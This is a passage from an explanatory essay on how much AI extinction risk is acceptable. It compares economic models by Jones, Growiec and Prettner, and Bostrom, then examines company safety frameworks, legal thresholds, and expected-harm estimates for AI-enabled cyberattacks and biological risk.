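They also calculate how much consumption people would give up every year to eliminate the risk. They use η = 1 here because at higher values people would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost everything. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption, leaving one-eighth. But the modeled economy grows at 30% a year, so consumption would return to today's level in about seven years.

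Even if p₃ and p₄ are only 1% each, people would give up at least 10% of consumption for complete safety, and about 25% with a 3% discount rate and 30% growth. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. These figures measure the value of complete safety, but a government also needs to know how much its spending would reduce the risk.

### What is prevention worth?

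Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes AI's arrival as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that amount is about 6% of GDP a year, which would be worth spending if it removed the whole risk.

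Jones's model allows for less effective spending. In its baseline, the risk of extinction in ten years' time is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, although it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones's practical conclusion was to spend at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

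The 15.8% figure doesn't fit Jones's own inputs. The removable half of the risk is 0.5%, and removing all of it would be worth $50,000 a person. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and, in the model, removes only two-thirds of that 0.5%. The model seems to count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the lost consumption from only one year. The simulations use the same structure, so their average is probably too high as well.

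Break-even analysis gives a more reliable test of the 1% proposal. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,500 per person. At $10 million per life, this spending breaks even if it lowers each person's chance of death by 0.085 percentage points. If the extinction risk is 1%, the spending has to eliminate 8.5% of that risk to break even.

Under Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness, this spending would lower the risk by only about 0.03 points and wouldn't pay for itself. But that assumption is a guess, and the first few billion dollars might do much more good than later ones. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. There is a case for spending far more than that even without knowing the best percentage of GDP.

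Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument about catastrophes in general. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these are about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. If such a catastrophe would kill five billion of nine billion people, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the risk from car accidents. If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting that risk by a tenth would be worth $10,000 to each American.

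More than half of the total comes from AI, where Shulman and Thornley say the estimates are most speculative. They argue that the numbers often don't need to be accurate, as long as the risk is above some low value. This break-even reasoning works well for cheap precautions, but it doesn't show how much risk a company may create.

### Deaths from delay

Growiec and Prettner's planner can refuse AI and avoid its dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day even without those dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building an AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

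Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, whose remaining life expectancy he puts at about 40 years. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The launch passes the cost-benefit test if x, the probability of extinction, is below about 97%. The limit is this high mainly because Bostrom assumes superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years. If it rose only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. With Bostrom's original life expectancies, a 3% discount rate would lower the limit to about 44%, because most of the extra centuries would count for very little.

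A gamble can raise life expectancy and still be unacceptable. Few people would support a plan that was certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each, though it would also raise average life expectancy, from 40 years to 42. Bostrom's calculation shows that a ban on superintelligence could mean giving up enormous benefits, but not that people should accept a 97% chance of death.

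Besides launching now or never, governments can wait if safety research is making progress. The 170,000 daily deaths come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would save more of today's population, in expectation, than launching now if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

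In Bostrom's model of this choice, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety progress is fairly slow but still fast enough to justify waiting, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the danger is extreme. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to the necessary capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

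The model assumes a constant death rate before the launch. A constant rate of 2.5% a year would give people 40 more years on average, but that is about three times the real rate. The real rate is only 0.8% because most people alive today aren't close to death. Using 2.5% would therefore overstate deaths during a short delay.

Timing matters in Jones's framework too. Houlden (2024) extended *The A.I. Dilemma* to let society pause while AI became safer. The original code missed some pauses that were worth taking, an error corrected in August 2025.

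In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as mostly favouring speed, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is one of the existing people whom Bostrom's argument is supposed to help, but at 58 he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. A critic in the online discussion of the paper expected people to cite its narrow calculation as a general argument for acceleration. Someone, apparently Bostrom, replied that he wouldn't endorse this way of judging the question all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view.

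In the note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but left it out for length. That analysis would have to include people who haven't been born.

### The weight of future generations

Suppose delaying AI by ten years would remove its extinction risk completely. At most 620 million people alive today, or about 8% of the population, would die because of the delay. If people alive today counted only their own survival, they might accept an extinction risk of up to 8% to avoid waiting. But if humanity could otherwise last a million years, a planner who cared equally about every generation would accept a risk of at most 1 in 100,000, because the delay would lose only ten good years in a million.

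Counting even one future generation tightens a limit based on lives. In his 2025 paper, Jones considers adding a generation the size of today's population. He values a newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old, so this addition triples the loss from extinction. That would lower the limit in the simple sum from 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 240,000.

Counting future people doesn't always lower the acceptable risk. In Jones's 2023 model with infinite consumption and η = 2, putting more weight on the future lowers it from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer.

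The 91% figure assumes that society must gamble now or lose those longer lives forever. If people could develop the same medicine safely a century later, almost all future generations would still benefit, so gambling now would gain them very little. The result also depends on adding up welfare across people. In a simple example from Jones, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population and justifies an extinction risk of up to 50%. By the same reasoning, doubling the number of births would justify the same risk, though many people would find that a much weaker reason to gamble with everyone's life.

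Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base their policy on a duty to create an enormous future population. Such a policy would require extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and most voters care only to a limited extent about whether future people exist. They argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk by almost as much, and that governments could add refuges and similar projects if citizens were willing to pay for them.

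A limit on extinction risk set this way would still be biased, because a loose limit benefits the people who set it at the expense of later generations, who can't vote. Leaders may also care more about their own survival than the species'. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* analyzes when to launch AGI and concludes that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people should be willing to take even larger ones.

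### What drives the differences

The table compares the highest acceptable risks under different assumptions. The risk in the simple sum recurs every year, while the others are one-time risks. The limit for 60-year lives comes from Bostrom's formula.

| Calculation | Main assumptions | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | $1 trillion a year, $10 million per life | 0.00125% a year |
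| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth, η = 2 | 0.001% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth, η = 1.5 | 0.28% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth, η = 1 | 45% |
| Jones | 10% growth, η = 2 | 4.9% |
| Jones | 10% growth, half the death rate, η = 2 | 29% |
| Jones | 10% growth, η = 1 (approximately) | 35% |
| Bostrom | 60 more years of life instead of 40 | 33% |
| Bostrom | 1,400 more years of life instead of 40 | 97% |

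With η = 2, Jones's limit is more than 4,000 times Growiec and Prettner's, even though Growiec and Prettner assume faster growth. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much better life today is than death. Jones bases this on the value of a statistical life, which makes a year of life worth six years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set the value of life at zero when consumption is at the minimum needed to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, so if average consumption is $47,000 a year, the minimum is $1 a year.

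With their baseline risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, roughly 70 times Jones's figure. It also means that life today has more than 99% of the maximum value it could reach, so extra wealth can justify almost no risk. If we keep their assumptions about growth, discounting and risk aversion but use Jones's value for a year of life, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

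There are reasons to value survival more highly than Jones does. Growiec and Prettner argue that people may accept a risk to their own lives more readily than humanity should accept a risk of extinction, since a family or a species can outlive any one member. Weitzman likewise thought that civilisation must be worth more than the value of a statistical life implies. But the 0.28% figure then rests on a judgement about how bad extinction would be, and a regulator who adopts it should defend that judgement directly, because evidence that people's risk aversion is around 1.5 isn't enough to support it.

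Risk aversion is also a weak basis for a limit, because economists estimate it from ordinary choices, such as how much to work or save. Nobody has observed how people choose between extinction and a thousandfold increase in wealth, and Growiec and Prettner call applying risk aversion to that choice "uncharted territory". They add that a few political leaders and company executives will probably make the decision, and may be much less averse to risk than the average person.

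These disagreements matter at the levels of risk that many experts consider realistic. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In Jones's model with η = 2, a 5% risk is slightly too high if AI only speeds up growth, but easily acceptable if AI also doubles lifespans. The same 5% risk is far above Growiec and Prettner's baseline limit.

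The option to delay can settle some of these cases. If safety research could cut a 5% extinction risk to 1%, it would save, in expectation, about as many people alive today as ordinary causes kill in five years. People who care only about those now alive should be willing to wait up to about five years for that research, and people who also care about later generations should be willing to wait much longer.

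## How are limits for frontier AI set now, and can expected harm supply them?

A limit that could be anywhere from 0.001% to 97% is little help to a company that must decide next month whether to release a model. AI companies mostly avoid stating an acceptable level of risk and rely on capability thresholds instead. But someone still has to justify setting a threshold at one level of capability rather than a lower or higher one, and expected harm could provide that justification.

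### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies derive their capability thresholds from a limit on risk. A company or regulator first sets the limit. Analysts then build risk models, which trace the paths from an AI system's capabilities to harm, and look for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. They use the same risk models to identify which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

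Suppose a regulator decides that a new AI model may add no more than 10 successful attacks a year on hospital computers. Analysts estimate that 1,000 criminal groups each try once a year and that 2% succeed. The model reaches the limit if it raises their success rate to 3%, so the capability threshold is a rise of one percentage point, which the company can test for in controlled trials. If the company can keep 90% of the groups from using the model, only 100 groups benefit, and the threshold becomes a rise of ten percentage points. If the number of groups doubles, the threshold halves, even though the model hasn't changed.

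Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds focused more on whether an ability could cause great harm than on how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, because criminals may have no access to the model or their targets may be well defended. Koessler and colleagues wanted risk estimates to inform capability thresholds without dictating them. They also suggested comparing the estimated risk with the risk limit before each major decision, in case the capability thresholds had missed something or gone out of date. Exceeding the limit could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests, without necessarily stopping a release.

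Since 2024, researchers have published methods for estimating AI risk step by step, and lawmakers have started to define catastrophic harm in numbers. Setting the limit still takes the three judgements that calculation can't settle, about harms and benefits, the cost of safeguards, and which way to err when in doubt. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that Meta assesses benefits alongside risks and that Anthropic weighs the two when defining its deployment standards. They doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits decisions with so much uncertainty and so many hard-to-quantify harms. They also find that companies often leave out the safety margins that would protect against errors in their assessments.

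### What companies and laws require

The table summarises the cyberattack thresholds that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collected from three companies' policies. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Company and level | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
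| OpenAI, Critical | The model creates zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | No threshold since February 2026 |

OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by severe harm but doesn't quantify "severe". A model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even if both companies had the same test results.

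Two releases in April 2026 show what a threshold can trigger. In one test, an attacker must complete 32 steps to take control of a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High. OpenAI then added safeguards, started a programme that gives trusted users wider access, and published its test results. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but this triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold, so any precautions were voluntary.

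*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm it would accept. Several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development.

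Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promise, which may differ from what the companies do, and they used a framework that one of the team, Siméon Campos, had helped to write. A reader who distrusts the percentages can still check the finding about risk tolerance by looking for a stated probability and severity in each document. The science of AI risk is young, which excuses some of the low scores but not all of them, because a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

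European law calls for more analysis but doesn't specify how to do it. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to model and estimate severe risks and to apply thresholds with a safety margin. But Ziosi and colleagues note that the Code accepts a single word, such as "moderate", as a risk estimate. The Code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that it doesn't define this standard and that experts haven't agreed on what would meet it.

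California and New York laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These figures set how severe an event must be, but not what probability of it is acceptable. Two companies could use the same legal definition while one tolerates a 10% yearly chance of a $1 billion event, an expected loss of $100 million a year, and the other tolerates a 0.1% chance, an expected loss of $1 million a year.

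California also leaves the content of each policy largely to the company. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own policy, but not for failing to meet a common standard. Precise promises therefore put a developer at greater risk of a fine than vague ones do.

### Expected harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to put companies' differing cyber thresholds on a common scale. They divide cybercrime into ten kinds of attack and estimate the yearly harm from each:

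Expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × loss per success

The harm AI adds is total harm with AI minus total harm without it. For the total without AI, they use $500 billion a year, which Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti published in 2026 after reviewing 27 earlier estimates. Its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report a crime and the FBI's figure doesn't cover the whole world.

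Password theft by fake emails shows how the calculation works. Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They then suppose that a company offers a model as capable as Mythos Preview to the public. It leads to 20% more attempts, and 12% of the extra ones succeed:

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

Repeating this for all ten kinds of attack gives $67.9 billion of added harm a year.

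| Attackers | Yearly harm without AI | Harm the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled criminals | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Organised fraud and ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Groups that break into large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Elite groups | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| State-level attackers | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |

The last step applies a multiplier for how the company releases the model. It reflects who can get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work, how often they escape detection and how much leaks out anyway. The multiplier is 1 for public access and 2 if the company publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. For access limited to vetted customers, it ranges from 0.001 for low-skilled criminals to 0.09 for state-level attackers,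 who can more easily pose as legitimate customers.

| Release | Added harm per year | Range if cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | $136 billion | $27 billion to $272 billion |
| Public access | $68 billion | $14 billion to $136 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39 billion | $8 billion to $79 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.3 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.6 billion |
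| Company staff only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with the $1 billion in the state laws. To keep the total below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access. That figure is 7.4% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion.

Apart from the $500 billion, almost every input is the team's own assumption. They chose the numbers of attacks to make the total $500 billion, and they had no measurements for the release multipliers. The result for public access is so far above $1 billion that it could stay above that figure even with large errors in the inputs. But for vetted customers, the added harm would exceed $1 billion if controls leaked just over three times as much as assumed.

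Some of the choices may also make the estimate too high, and others too low. The calculation ignores defenders' use of AI, which might prevent much of the ordinary fraud. If it prevented all the harm from the two least skilled groups, $18 billion would remain. The calculation also applies AI's higher success rates only to the extra attacks, though existing criminals would surely use the model too. If they reached the same success rates in the six most common kinds of attack, the added harm from those kinds would be about $164 billion a year instead of $68 billion.

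The comparison with the law is loose as well. The $1 billion in California's law is property damage from a single incident, while the $68 billion is a yearly total that comes mostly from small frauds, none of which is a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

#### The minimum threshold

They propose that every company add safeguards once a model can, at least sometimes, complete the whole 32-step attack within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Higher thresholds would cover finding flaws without human help and breaking into well-defended targets.

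Anterola and colleagues set this minimum at the first completed attack because no model before 2026 had completed one, and because a boundary between none and some is harder to dispute than a particular percentage. They acknowledge that it doesn't come from the dollar calculation. In that calculation, a model that failed every attempt would still add $49.9 billion in harm a year, because the harm from ordinary fraud doesn't depend on the test. A limit of $1 billion would therefore rule out public release long before a model completed the attack.

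The boundary is less solid than presented. To keep one lucky attempt from triggering safeguards, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the proposed method, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. Missing a dangerous model is the more worrying error. A model that could complete the attack 5% of the time would fail ten attempts in a row, and so pass, about 60% of the time. With 50 attempts, it would pass only 8% of the time.

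The dollar calculation is more useful for judging access controls. It shows that, on these assumptions, keeping out half of criminals, or even 90%, would be far too little. An auditor can also use it to decide what to measure, such as how often false identities pass the company's checks.

### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons but do not produce a result. Cybercrime is common enough to provide data on attempts, successes and losses, much as van Dantzig could use ordinary high tides to estimate rare ones. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that researchers lack such data. Experts can estimate all three quantities, but nobody can check the estimates against past attacks.

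It is also hard to tell how much a model's knowledge would help an attacker. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, from planning to release. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning properly and a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing all the practical stages. A model that made the planning perfect would only double the overall chance of success, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. Models already do very well on tests of planning knowledge, while the practical stages still depend heavily on laboratory skill and physical materials.

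This is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker who fails at one practical stage may have another way through it, and automated laboratories may make practical skill less important. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole process, still has room for models to improve, and has been confirmed by outsiders. Anthropic's trials come closest. In them, participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so these differences may be due to chance.

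Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a form for a future threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. Safeguards would apply if the overall chance of success rose by more than a chosen factor, such as two, even near the top of the simulated range, and if the rise came from the practical stages. Until somebody collects those estimates, a precise figure for biology would give a false impression of knowledge. Companies can still take precautions without one, as OpenAI did when it treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

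### Rate of progress in AI research

Models that do AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner, leaving people less time to prepare. No single path leads from faster research to a particular loss, so Anterola and colleagues measure the rate of model improvement instead of expected harm.

OpenAI's threshold is a full generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress, if automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum of five times the normal rate for at least three months.

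They chose three months so that the first two thresholds would represent the same amount of extra progress, 12 months' worth. Three months at five times the normal rate brings 15 months' worth of progress instead of three, and a year at twice the normal rate brings 24 months' worth instead of 12.

To measure progress, they use an index that combines scores from many tests. On Anthropic's version, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's earlier models had improved by 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times.

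That pace was, however, faster than the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold. If it lasted a year and was due to automation, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but never the shared minimum. The two thresholds are equivalent only for a company that runs at exactly five times the normal rate for three months or twice the normal rate for a year. The shared minimum also takes its factor of five from what companies had already accepted, and nobody has calculated that progress at four times the normal rate would be safe.

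### A break-even sum for one safeguard

A cost-benefit test of a safeguard doesn't need an agreed limit on risk. Suppose a company offers the public a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and considers restricting those abilities to customers whose identity it has checked. The checks would cost $40 million a year. They would also inconvenience or exclude 400,000 programmers and security workers, who would each lose benefits worth $400 a year, or $160 million in total. The full cost is $200 million a year. If the checks would remove 80% of the harm that the model adds, then:

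Break-even added harm = $200 million ÷ 0.8 = $250 million a year

If all the harm came from one kind of attack costing $20 billion, the checks would break even if the yearly chance of an attack were 1.25%. A company that ignored its users' losses would calculate a break-even harm of only $50 million, so it might restrict a useful model for too little gain.

The checks would pass even if Anterola and colleagues' figure of $67.9 billion for public access were 100 times too high, so its uncertainty doesn't affect this decision.

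Whether a more expensive safeguard is worthwhile depends on how much harm the model adds. Suppose the company could also withdraw these abilities from its checked customers, who would lose benefits worth $10 billion a year. That would remove the remaining 20% of the harm, so it is worthwhile only if that 20% is at least $10 billion. If the model adds $67.9 billion in harm before any checks, the remaining harm is $13.6 billion, and the company should withdraw the abilities. If the model adds only a quarter as much, the remaining harm is $3.4 billion, and the company should keep offering them. A fixed limit of $1 billion would require withdrawal in both cases, because it does not depend on what users would lose.

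Some excluded users would have repaired software with the model before criminals attacked it. If losing those repairs cancelled a tenth of the original harm reduction, the checks would remove only 72% of the harm, and the break-even figure would rise to $278 million. The analyst should then exclude the value of those repairs from the users' $160 million to avoid counting the same loss twice.

Criminals might also switch to another company's model, so the case for any one company's safeguards weakens as the number of good alternatives grows. If 90% of the harm prevented by the checks moved to other models, the checks would reduce total harm by only 8%. Legitimate users could switch too, and if that cut their losses by 90%, to $16 million, the total cost would be $56 million and the break-even harm would be $700 million a year.

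### Measuring risk against rivals' models

Companies use this reasoning when they judge a model by its marginal risk relative to what competitors already offer. Applied one release at a time, it can let total risk rise substantially. Suppose a rule allows any company to release a model that adds at most $100 million a year of expected harm to what existing models cause. Twelve such releases could add up to $1.2 billion a year without anyone breaking the rule. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect and note that companies don't share a baseline. Some compare a new model with their own previous one, some with competitors' models, and others with human performance or an earlier state of the world.

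There are still good reasons to consider rivals' models. A company controls only the risk it adds. If criminals can already use an equally capable model, withholding another may prevent little harm while depriving honest users of its benefits. If total risk is already too high, a limit on it could also block a safer model that would draw users away from a more dangerous one.

European transport regulators use a related principle, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. This works well for trains because a new train usually replaces an old one, but a new AI model often adds to what is available. If the old model's weights are public, it stays in circulation, and criminals can use whichever model suits them or combine the two.

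The argument from rivals is also weaker when each company relies on it. OpenAI might consider a release harmless because Google's model is available, and Google might then consider its next release harmless because OpenAI's is, even though together they could have prevented harm that neither could prevent alone. Anthropic describes safety as a collective action problem, and Google DeepMind says its framework will reduce risk effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection. A company that compares its model with rivals' models should at least count only those that criminals can already use, and should allow for safeguards that make a rival's model harder to misuse than its test scores suggest.

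A fixed baseline prevents the drift. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. For its cyber threshold, Google DeepMind compares a model's help with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues fix the years from which they calculate the normal rate of AI progress. If they kept updating that rate, steady acceleration would keep raising it, and progress might never look unusually fast.

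Fixed baselines become harder to measure over time. Jackson and colleagues report that as attackers use AI in less obvious ways, researchers will struggle to identify attacks made without it. Good records of today's attacks will therefore be valuable later. For now, regulators could use marginal risk to assess what one release changes, and a fixed baseline to assess whether all releases together have raised risk too much. No company can make the second assessment alone, because it doesn't know enough about its competitors' models or their users.

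### Who should set the limit?

Koessler and colleagues think governments should ideally set limits on risk, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A company gains from a release, so it has an incentive to call the remaining danger acceptable. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aircraft accidents, and manufacturers have to meet it.

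Companies know much more about their models than governments do, but governments know more about terrorists, criminals and weak points in national defences. Neither can estimate the risk well without the other's information. It would be sensible for a regulator to set the limit and share what it knows about attackers, while companies estimate the risk and choose how to reduce it. Koessler and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage, because a limit on risk doesn't tie companies to today's safeguards and gives them a reason to find cheaper ones. But the regulator would need enough expertise to check the companies' estimates, and perhaps to make its own.

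Anterola and colleagues find that no existing body can compel companies to meet a shared threshold and punish them if they don't. Oversight inside companies is also weak. Stelling and colleagues rated 12 companies, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. It was often unclear who had the final say over a release. Until regulators act, Koessler and colleagues would rather have companies set explicit limits than keep accepting risks without stating them.

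Expertise doesn't give officials or engineers the right to decide how much danger other people should bear. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to consult the public or to use panels drawn from several affected groups. Such a panel could debate whether $10 billion in benefits justifies a $3.4 billion expected loss when the benefits and losses fall on different people. It couldn't check the $3.4 billion figure, so it would still depend on the companies' and regulators' estimates. National panels would also leave out many of the people at risk, because an attacker in one country can use a model against a target in another.

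The regulator would also have to decide what the limit applies to. Anterola and colleagues compare each model separately with a $1 billion limit, so the total can rise with the number of models. A limit on the total would prevent this, but the regulator would have to divide it among companies, as with the power plants, and a newcomer might find that its rivals had already used the whole allowance. Companies' policies have a similar gap. Companies usually judge cyberattacks, biological weapons and other risks one at a time, and Ziosi and colleagues find that the policies rarely specify how to judge a model that falls just below every threshold.
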